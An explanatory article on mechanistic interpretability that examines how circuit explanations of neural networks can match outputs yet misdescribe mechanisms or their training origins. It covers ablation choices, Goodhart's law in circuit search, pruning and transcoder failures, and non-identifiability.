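# When a circuit explanation fits a neural network's behaviour but not the training that produced it

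## What does a circuit explanation claim, and what does it leave open about training?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the values a network calculates between input and output, and look for a circuit, which is a small set of internal parts that accounts for one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. To test a proposed circuit, they usually disable the rest of the network and check whether the outputs stay roughly the same. A circuit can pass this test and still misdescribe what the network does. Even when the description is correct, the explanation of why training produced that circuit can be wrong.

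### From weights to circuits

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. After training, the weights are the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input, so they change with the input.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. A language model in training reads some text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a formula, the loss, turns the error of its predictions into a single number. Gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

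new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Training makes small corrections to the network, over and over, across an enormous body of text. No term in the formula for these corrections refers to circuits or to anything a programmer would recognise as an algorithm. If the finished network contains a circuit or an algorithm, many small corrections produced it.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and a series of checkpoints gives a rough history of the network. The seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its data. Changing only the seed produces a different network, and the differences sometimes matter. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that small events early in a run can push a model in a direction it cannot recover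 from.

Most current language models are transformers, which stack many similar layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head scores the tokens so far for relevance (it "attends" to some more than others), takes a weighted mix of the information stored there, and adds the result to a list of numbers for the current token. Other blocks in the layer transform each position separately and add their results to the same list. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that because components add their results to a shared list, researchers can split the computation into each component's contribution.

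A graph can represent a neural network's whole calculation, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour.

A standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name (Mary) a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The paper explains this with a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers attention away from "John". A last group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

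Wang and colleagues found these heads mainly by interfering with them. Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see how the output changes. The crudest version sets the activity to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average. They therefore substituted the average activity over prompts with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name appears twice and keeps the rest.

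Activation patching is a related method in which the researcher overwrites some activations during one run with activations stored from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). If replacing a head's activations with those from an unrelated prompt weakens the model's preference for "Mary", the head's original activations contributed to that preference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied how they corrupted the input and measured the effect, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

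Researchers usually judge a finished circuit by its faithfulness, a term with two different meanings. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which is the accuracy with which an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. In practice, researchers mostly score faithfulness by comparing the circuit's outputs with the model's. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, averaged over many prompts. The gap was 3.56 for the full model, and the circuit on its own came within 0.46 of that, so they credit it with 87% of the model's performance.

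This is better evidence than fitting a curve, since the remaining parts come from the network itself and keep their original weights. But it compares two averages, so a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the other half could still score well. Stricter scores compare outputs prompt by prompt, but they are also based only on outputs.

### How it works and why it is there

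A mechanism claim is about how the trained network computes an output, and an origin claim is about why training produced that mechanism and not another. Suppose, as in an example from Saphra's interview, that a neuron (a single unit in the network) becomes active whenever a language model is about to produce French, and that increasing its activation produces more French. The natural mechanism claim is that the model uses this neuron to switch into French. The natural origin claim is that training produced the neuron because a French switch lowered the loss on French text.

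The claim about the mechanism could be true even if the claim about its origin is false. The neuron may switch the model's output to French but have first formed as a detector of accented letters, which was useful when the model could do little else. Later training could then have built the French output around the existing neuron.

Conversely, the origin claim could be right about why the model has a French switch while the mechanism claim points to the wrong part. Training may have built the switch for exactly the reason given, but out of other neurons. The neuron in question may only interact strongly with them, so that disturbing it disrupts the model's French. Saphra warns that shutting off a neuron can destroy performance on a task even when the neuron doesn't do the job the researcher imagines.

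Experiments on the finished network provide evidence about the mechanism claim but very little about the origin claim. Testing the origin claim requires evidence from training, which can come from earlier checkpoints, runs with other seeds, or a deliberately altered run.

Wang and colleagues' paper contains an example of this gap. When they knocked out all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job took over. The experiment directly supports the mechanism claim that the model has backup heads. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that these heads may exist because the model was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing. The hypothesis is plausible, and they ask for more work on it, but no knockout in the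 finished model can test it. That would require training the same model without dropout and checking whether the backup heads still appear.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that people tend to explain an event by its proximal mechanisms, those immediately responsible for it. A circuit is a proximal explanation of an output. What training did is a more distant cause, which Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, call the ultimate cause.

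### Goodhart's law, twice over

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people put pressure on them for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model this with a true goal G, a measure M and a discrepancy ξ, so that M = G + ξ. M and G may be strongly correlated across all candidates. But selecting only the candidates with the highest M favours large ξ as well as large G, and the correlation can vanish among those selected.

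The harm from selecting for a high measure M instead of the goal G depends on how often the discrepancy ξ between them is very large. If ξ follows a bell curve, the correlation between M and G fades extremely slowly as selection tightens. If ξ has a heavy tail, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, a higher M can come to mean a lower G. For heavy tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how strict selection should be. If the overall correlation between M and G is 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% of candidates may already do harm. If it is 0.99, the limit is 14%.

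A circuit explanation comes out of two selections of this sort, one after the other.

Training selects weights by their loss on the training examples, a measure that stands in for the goal of performing well on unseen data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat overfitting, where a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, as an instance of Goodhart's law. The prediction loss also depends only on outputs, so two sets of weights that produce the same outputs through different internal computations have the same loss. A low-loss network may therefore contain structures that it did not need to achieve that loss. Saphra gives the example of image classifiers that improved when researchers stopped them from forming neurons specialised for a single class.

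A researcher wants to describe what the network does inside, but selects a circuit by its faithfulness score, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the network's outputs. There are many circuits to choose from, since 144 attention heads alone allow more than 10⁴³ subsets. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that researchers often use the same score to find a circuit and to evaluate it. They took pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found in language models, and checked which better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. Depending on the method, the faithfulness score favoured the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

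Among circuits that Geng and colleagues made by randomly editing published ones, the figure on the same four tasks was only 4.4% to 7.8%. We would expect such a difference if searching for high-scoring circuits makes the score less reliable, though the two pools of circuits differ in other ways too. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the score measures how close whole probability distributions are, while the check counts matching answers. The check also tests only behaviour, so a circuit that passes it could still be the wrong mechanism.

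Not everyone who describes this problem calls it Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the name for overfitting. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) uses it for explanation scores whose validity can "wear off" once developers aim at them, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* uses it for scores that its authors pushed close to the maximum without improving the explanations. The latter paper deals with explanations that pick out important input words, not with circuits. Work on circuits uses other terms. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to search for circuits, calls it reward hacking when a high score is an artefact of the reward. Geng and colleagues call their finding an "objective-level recovery gap". Biderman and colleagues do not invoke Goodhart when they criticise explanations that ignore training. Applying Goodhart's law to circuit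 discovery is therefore partly an interpretation, though a modest one.

### Three ways to be wrong

A circuit explanation can describe a mechanism that the network does not use. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that a circuit may agree with the full model on a single input while computing a vastly different function, just as two curves can cross at one point. Testing on more inputs makes such a coincidence less likely, but only for inputs of the kind tested. *MechRL* adds other checks. Removing the circuit from the full model should destroy the behaviour, a random circuit of the same size should fail, and the circuit should contain the components that people had already identified by hand. The last check is the most direct, but it is possible only where someone has already identified those components.

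An explanation can also name just one of several mechanisms that fit equally well (non-identifiability). Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. Each circuit alone matches the model's output perfectly but is only half of the mechanism. Their real circuit has a milder form of the problem, because a simpler version, without the backup heads and some others, matched the full model's output about as well. To tell the two versions apart, they knocked out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and compared the effects. The simpler circuit failed this test quickly. The fuller one matched the model under random knockouts, but when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some where circuit and model differed by 87% of the original effect.

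An explanation can describe a mechanism correctly but be wrong about why training produced it. The claim that dropout led to the backup heads may or may not be wrong in this way. Better faithfulness scores wouldn't settle this, because two different training histories can produce the same final weights, and any test on those weights would give the same result regardless of which history produced them.

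In an ICML position paper, Biderman and colleagues argue that most circuit analysis studies a single model, and often a single checkpoint of it. They write that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually don't know whether it also exists in the next larger model, under another seed, or halfway through training. "Most" is their judgement, not a count. Wang and colleagues' study largely fits this description, and they concede part of the criticism. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they found that a small set of heads again had a direct effect on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

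## How does searching for a good fit lead to a wrong explanation?

A researcher who scores a thousand candidate circuits and keeps the best one will usually overestimate it, even if the score is right on average. The reason is statistical and has nothing to do with neural networks. As in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, let a candidate's score S be its true quality T (how closely it matches the network's internal computation) plus an error N. Suppose that T and N are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, where zero stands for the average candidate. The expected true quality of a candidate with score S is then

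expected T = S × σT² / (σT² + σN²)

where σT² is the variance (the spread) of true quality across candidates and σN² is the variance of the error.

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, because T and N then have the same distribution and each accounts for half of their sum, S, on average. A candidate that scores 4 points above average is then probably only 2 points better than average. If the error variance is a quarter of the other variance, the fraction rises to four fifths.

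Searching more candidates widens the gap between the best candidate's score and its true quality. With both variances at 1, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 on average and has a true quality of about 2.3. The best of a million scores about 6.9 and has a true quality of about 3.4. The larger search finds a better candidate, but the score overstates that candidate's quality by about 3.4 points instead of 2.3.

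Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form of the law and regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems for agents that are part of their own environment, rates it as the easiest form to correct, because Bayes' rule shows that every score should be multiplied by the fraction above. This form is also fairly harmless, because the correction doesn't change the ranking and the top scorer is still the best bet.

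This correction is hard to apply to circuits. The fraction depends on how much true quality varies, and nobody can measure true quality directly in a trained language model. The formula also assumes normal distributions, which excludes the heavy-tailed errors that do the most harm in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model.

The usual precaution is to rescore the circuit that fit best, using prompts that were not part of the search. This works if the errors in the two scores are independent. Fresh prompts remove the error that comes from a chance fit to the search prompts, but not an error that both scores share. The scores can share an error because both normally use the same method to switch off the rest of the network.

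### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much that method matters. They rescored Wang and colleagues' names circuit in GPT-2 small, which originally scored 87%, using small changes to the procedure. The original test replaced whole components with their averages at particular positions in the prompt.

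Miller and colleagues first ablated connections instead of whole components. This is more precise because overwriting a connection changes the input of only one later component, while overwriting a component changes what every later component receives. The median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name over the wrong one more strongly than the full model did. They find this worrying because ablating connections at particular positions best fits what Wang and colleagues had claimed. The score fell when they used activations from an unrelated prompt instead of the average, and also when they ablated at every position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely.

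Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging them gives a substantially higher figure than comparing two averages. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the per-prompt figures could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

Some of this is error in the score, but Miller and colleagues also show that different ablations can define different correct answers. Their example is a tiny transformer that was never trained. A compiler wrote its weights directly from a known program, which reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the characters' position numbers. These are the same for every input, so overwriting the connection with activations from another input changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. But overwriting it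 with zeros destroys the position numbers and breaks the program.

Earlier researchers treated the zero-ablation circuit as the true one for this network and found that three automated search methods failed to recover it fully. All three methods swapped in activations from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuit that is correct under swapping, they found that all three had recovered it perfectly.

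The same choice arises for GPT-2 small. A circuit tested with zero ablation must include both whatever makes the model output a name at all and the part that picks the right name, while a circuit tested by ablation with averages needs only the second part. A faithfulness score is therefore incomplete without its ablation method, and two researchers can report different circuits for what they call the same behaviour without either having made a mistake.

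### Errors that grow with the search

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three other ways in which a measure can fail, and these can do more damage than ordinary noise.

In the extremal form, selection pushes candidates into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. One of their examples is an instrument that under-reads wind speeds above its design limit. Suppose output matching had proved a good guide among circuits that people assembled by hand. An optimiser could then produce circuits of ten units in a network of thousands, with activations unlike any that occur when the network runs normally. The success of output matching on hand-built circuits would be weak evidence that it works for these.

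In the causal form, someone raises the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models tuned to get high scores from an imperfect scoring model, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length correlates with quality, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. In the crudest case in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, a teacher changes the grades. An interpretability researcher could do something similar by changing how a model behaves under the test but not changing the explanation.

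The adversarial form requires another agent with its own aims, such as a company that wants to hide what its model relies on. Slack and colleagues built such a model, a classifier that used a sensitive attribute to make its decisions, but two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, did not rank that attribute as the most important. An ordinary circuit search involves no such agent, so its errors belong to the other three forms.

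### High scores for random explanations

Jennifer Hsia and colleagues carried out the equivalent of changing the grades in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Their explanations are highlighted words in a text, which a benchmark called ERASER scored with two numbers, both based on the model's confidence in its original prediction:

sufficiency = confidence given only the highlighted words − confidence given the full text

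comprehensiveness = confidence given the full text − confidence given the text without the highlighted words

Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive with confidence 0.7, and its confidence drops to 0.4 without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the size of this drop, 0.3. The maximum for this review is 0.7, which would require confidence to drop to zero.

Both numbers depend on how the model handles texts with words removed, and such texts are easy to recognise. Hsia and colleagues trained a second model to tell whether an input was a full text, the highlighted words alone, or the text without them. They then put a wrapper around the original model. For a full text, the wrapper returned the original model's answer. For the highlighted words alone, it returned confidence 1 in the original prediction, and for the text without them, confidence 0.

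On film reviews, with the top 10% of words highlighted, comprehensiveness changed as follows:

| How the words were chosen | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The wrapper did not change the predictions on full reviews or the highlighted words. Words picked at random scored higher with the wrapper than every real method did without it.

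The experiment shows that the score depends on how the model behaves on inputs it never normally receives, and that this behaviour can vary freely without affecting anything the explanation is about. Circuit tests overwrite activations instead of deleting words, but they also put the network in a state it never normally enters. The experiment is not evidence that ordinary explanations had inflated scores in 2023, because nobody builds such a wrapper by accident.

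### When pruning builds the circuit it was meant to find

A circuit search can take advantage of such unusual states without anyone intending it. The clearest evidence comes from work on models that researchers designed to be easy to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which most weights had to be zero, so that each part of the network had few connections. They then extracted circuits by pruning. The pruning algorithm gives each node (a single activation in the network) an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

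task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

where λ is the price of keeping a node. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss. Gao and colleagues also removed the circuit's nodes from the full model and found that performance collapsed. By the usual standards the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

An independent replication in 2026 confirmed much of this. On two of three simple language tasks, the weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits, which also looked readable. On the third, the advantage was smaller, and only some of the sparse models showed it. But the replication also tested whether the circuits described the models they came from, and often they did not.

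One test used a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model completes a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he" to match the name. In the nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model learns this rule from ordinary text, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but 30 is still very few. Earlier work on images went further and found masks that made networks with random weights perform well.

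This result depends partly on the pruning algorithm's objective, which is to minimise the loss on the task's correct answers rather than the difference between the circuit's output and the model's. An algorithm that had to copy the model's outputs could not have scored well on a rule that the model doesn't follow. But the other tests used real tasks, where the model and the circuit mostly give the same answers, and the circuits still went wrong.

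The circuit for the ordinary pronoun task relied almost entirely on one attention head. In the full model, this head attends from the end of the sentence back to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word, because pruning had removed everything that determined where it attends. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active on names and almost inactive on other words, so an equal mix of all the words contained little except the signal from the name. Someone reading the circuit would miss the step in which the model finds the name.

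Some individual nodes also had different functions in the pruned circuit and the full model. One was active on female names in the circuit and on male names in the full model. Another identified questions in the circuit, which helped decide between a question mark and a full stop. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question.

So it isn't enough to check that the right components are present. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) found a similar problem in GPT-2 after pruning, which here means removing parts of the model to make it smaller. Faumi removed 30% of the neurons in the blocks that process each position separately. All 26 heads of the names circuit remained, but the name mover heads now pushed against the right name, and the model chose it only 17.7% of the time.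 By a standard measure of overall prediction quality, this model was less damaged than one that had lost random attention heads.

The most informative test in the replication used new inputs. The task was a simplified version of the names problem, with sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is the pronoun for the first name, "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

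The full model was right 89% of the time on mixed prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly use the first name. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits with a low loss. Many of these were almost never right on same-gender prompts. They had fitted the mixed prompts with the wrong rule, and no score on mixed prompts could have revealed it. The runs also gave different results from each other, although they all pruned the same model with the same settings.

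Gao and colleagues replaced the removed nodes with their average activity, while the replication set them to zero. The researcher switched to zeros early on because they gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The circuits that Gao and colleagues published may therefore be more faithful than the replication's. The switch to zeros is itself a small case of Goodhart's law, because the researcher chose the method for its better score.

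These problems are not a reason to avoid training models with few nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined such models one weight at a time and found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights had an understandable function, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, is part of the reason so few nodes can do so much. Before a component reads a token's list of numbers, the network divides the list by its overall size, which keeps activations in a steady range during training.

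Suppose many nodes in the full model together contribute 2 units towards the word "she", in a list of overall size 10. Dividing by the size gives a signal of 0.2 for "she". A pruned circuit keeps only a few of those nodes, which contribute 0.3 units. But pruning has also removed nearly everything else, so the size of the list has fallen to 1 and the signal after division is 0.3. The circuit now favours "she" more strongly than the full model does, even though its nodes contribute only 15% as much.

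Researchers can prevent this amplification by freezing the normalisation. They run the full model first, record the size it divides by at each step, and make the circuit divide by the same numbers. In the replication, circuits with frozen normalisation had to be much larger to reach the same loss, as expected if the small ones had relied on amplification. Freezing did not reliably make circuits more faithful. Circuits with frozen normalisation did better on same-gender prompts for the larger of two models but worse for the smaller one. The worse result surprised the researcher, though an unlucky choice of settings may explain it.

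*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether pruning a finished image classifier makes its decisions simpler. It used a milder version of this safeguard, in which each step divides by at least the full model's number. Without the safeguard, circuits from the unpruned and moderately pruned models reproduced their models' decisions much less well, while circuits from heavily pruned models lost little, so a comparison would have made pruned models look simpler. With the safeguard, and when circuits matched their models equally well, the pruned models' circuits were slightly larger, with 15.6% to 15.9% of the nodes against 15.0% for the unpruned model.

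Zhang also tested the circuits on a measure that the search had not optimised. He damaged the classifier by removing 70% of its weights, then put back only the removed weights inside the circuit for one class of images, such as alligators. Added up over 100 classes, this undid 81% or 93% of the damage, depending on the pruning method. Putting back the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. This is stronger evidence than another score of the kind the search optimised, because if a circuit had only been fitted to match the outputs, there would be no reason to expect it to contain the weights whose removal did the damage.

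### Substitutes that compute the answer differently

Pruning at least keeps the network's own parts, whereas another approach replaces them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders, each of which is a substitute for one block of a network, trained to predict the block's output from its input. A transcoder consists of many units called features, and its training penalises having many of them active at once. Researchers can then trace a circuit through a handful of active features instead of thousands of neurons, but the circuit they trace belongs to the substitute.

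Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example where the substitute goes wrong. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so one term handles positive inputs and the other negative inputs. A transcoder trained on random lists whose entries are mostly zero learns these same two terms for each entry.

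Olah then made one particular list appear again and again in the transcoder's training data: p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]. The transcoder developed a new feature for it:

contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three entries of x, and λ and b are adjustable numbers. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the list p has a sum of 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature outputs p, which is the right answer. If a list has only one nonzero entry among the first three, the sum is at most 1 and the feature outputs zero.

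The output on p is correct, but the original network handles the three entries separately and does not treat p specially. The transcoder does better on its training objective by memorising p, because the objective penalises one active feature less than three. Such features appeared only when the data contained a repeated list and the training penalised active features, and they became stronger as either the repetition or the penalty increased. Real training text is full of repeated passages, so these conditions are not unusual, but Olah calls the note very preliminary and the example is tiny.

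His proposed remedy is to compare the two networks' Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The networks' outputs agree at p, but their Jacobians differ there. Increasing the first input of the original network increases only the first output. In the memorising feature with the numbers above, the same change raises the sum p·x, so the first three outputs all rise.

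Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference between the two tables. Computing the full tables would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies both by a random direction and compares the results, which is equivalent on average. In the toy problem, the penalty removed the memorising feature, but the features for the three entries remained slightly distorted.

The slopes are now a target too, but Olah points out that a transcoder could match them without matching the mechanism. A feature with large weights and a strongly negative offset can contribute steep slopes while barely active, so it adds almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because networks probably store more features than they have neurons, so each neuron serves several. Some of the slopes in the table would then be by-products of this sharing, and a good explanation should leave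 them out.

Olah also suggests that an ordinary transcoder can't go very far wrong, because it has to reproduce the network's state after every layer. Two sorting programs may work differently, but if their memory must agree after every step, they are probably the same program.

Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a feature that persists through ten layers counts only once. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026), these transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps.

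The demonstration uses a hand-built network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. The network computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1), and does the same for c and d. If a and b differ, one of their two neurons outputs 1, and if they are equal, both output 0. The second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only when the inputs in each pair differ.

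A cross-layer transcoder reproduced this network perfectly on all sixteen possible inputs using eight features, all in the first layer, that acted as a lookup table. Four of them recognised the four inputs for which the answer is yes and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A transcoder trained on each layer separately found the two real steps. The cross-layer transcoder missed them because its training penalises every active feature but adds almost no penalty when an active feature writes to further layers. Some versions do penalise writing, but the penalty depends on the combined length of what a feature writes, so writing with strength 1 to four layers adds a penalty of √4 = 2 instead of 4.

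In the toy example, the lookup table correctly predicts the network's output on all sixteen possible inputs but makes a false prediction about an intervention. Ablating the second-layer neuron in the real network destroys the answer, while in the substitute's circuit the second layer contributes no step that could fail. The substitute could still be considered good enough, and the example weak, if circuits matter only for predicting the network's output on those inputs.

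The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features as later layers, but this pattern did not appear when each layer had its own transcoder. In Gemma 2, a small Google model, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model completes the text of a common software licence. The layer-by-layer version showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs plus a memorised correction, while the cross-layer version showed almost pure memorisation. Turning down the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and a similar change occurred in a made-up licence, so those features seem to be real and general. But nobody knows the true mechanism, and the cross-layer explanation could be right in this case.

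The obvious fix is to apply a separate penalty for each layer that a feature writes to. The team that reported the finding had not tried this. Someone else tried it while training cross-layer transcoders for the Qwen 3 language models and saw little change in how active features were distributed across the layers.

### Testing with harder ablations

A circuit test usually removes everything outside the circuit at once, so errors can cancel. Suppose three nodes contribute +5, −5 and +2 to the right answer. A circuit that keeps only the third node has the same total as the full model and gets a perfect score. But the other two nodes matter, because removing only the first would change the total to −3, and removing only the second would change it to 7. A search over thousands of nodes can find many such cancellations.

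The solution is to remove the nodes outside the circuit in many different combinations. If they play no part in the behaviour, the output shouldn't depend on which of them are on. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as mechanistically faithful if any set of parts that includes the needed ones is enough to reproduce the output. The paper applies this definition to weights instead of activations. Its method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original, and trains the pieces so that only a few are needed for any one input.

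Nobody can check every combination, since just twenty unneeded pieces allow more than a million. An earlier version of the method tried combinations at random, which exposes common cancellations but can miss rare ones. The version by Bushnaq and colleagues searches for the combinations that damage the output most and trains the pieces to withstand those as well. It worked on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Most published circuits consist of attention heads or transcoder features and have never been tested this way, although Wang and colleagues took an early step towards it by searching for the most damaging knockouts in GPT-2 small.

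With enough freedom, a search for damage will also break a correct circuit by combining many small random effects that add up on one input. Researchers can limit this by making the search choose a single pattern of ablation for a whole batch of inputs, so that it can't tailor the noise to each one. They again have to decide how much freedom to allow, and that decision may determine whether a circuit passes.

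## Can several different explanations fit the same behaviour?

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible setting of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations pass the same tests equally well. This differs from noise in a score because running the same tests on more data of the same kind won't separate the explanations.

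### Two ways to compute one function

The function XOR (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Here are two ways to compute it:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
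| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs are identical but the intermediate values are not. Each method also fits into a network with two neurons:

OR/AND network: y = ReLU(A + B) − 2 × ReLU(A + B − 1)

Difference network: y = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

Ablation distinguishes the two networks. Setting the second neuron of the OR/AND network to zero changes the output for (1,1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the outputs for the other three inputs unchanged. Setting either neuron of the difference network to zero makes the output wrong for (0,1) or (1,0), while the output for (1,1) stays at 0.

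This makes the problem look easier than it is, because each network has only two neurons and we already know what both do. In a trained network, a researcher has to decide what a neuron's activation stands for. The first neuron of the OR/AND network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. It computes "A or B" if we count activations above 0.5 as true, but "A and B" if we set the threshold at 1.5. The second reading fails in this network because it counts both 0 and 1 as false, and those activations lead to different outputs even though the other neuron is at 0 in both cases. Larger networks have spare neurons, and more of these readings fit their behaviour.

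### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they did so using the two strategies researchers apply to larger models.

The "where-then-what" strategy first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts. Researchers tested it on a small network by running each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and kept the 85 circuits that made no mistakes. They then searched for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, where every label had to follow from the labels of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had about 536 valid labellings each on average, for a total of 45,543 valid explanations of the same network.

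The "what-then-where" strategy starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that behave like its intermediate values. It tests them with a swap called an interchange intervention. Suppose we run the OR/AND method on (0,1) but take the value of "A and B" from a run on (1,1). Now "A or B" and "A and B" are both true, so the answer changes from 1 to 0. If some group of neurons represents "A and B", then copying the group's activations from the network's run on (1,1) into its run on (0,1) should also change the network's answer from 1 to 0. The score is the share of swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

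Méloux and colleagues tried only two of the 56 candidate algorithms they could have written down for XOR, and found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. This is more worrying than the 85 circuits, since interventions were supposed to distinguish rival algorithms. There may be so many perfect scores partly because XOR has only four inputs, so there are just 16 ways to pair a run with a donor run.

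The counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A network that computes something twice would then have two "incompatible" explanations, although a good description would mention both copies. But this duplication can't explain why two different algorithms both score perfectly.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanations. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

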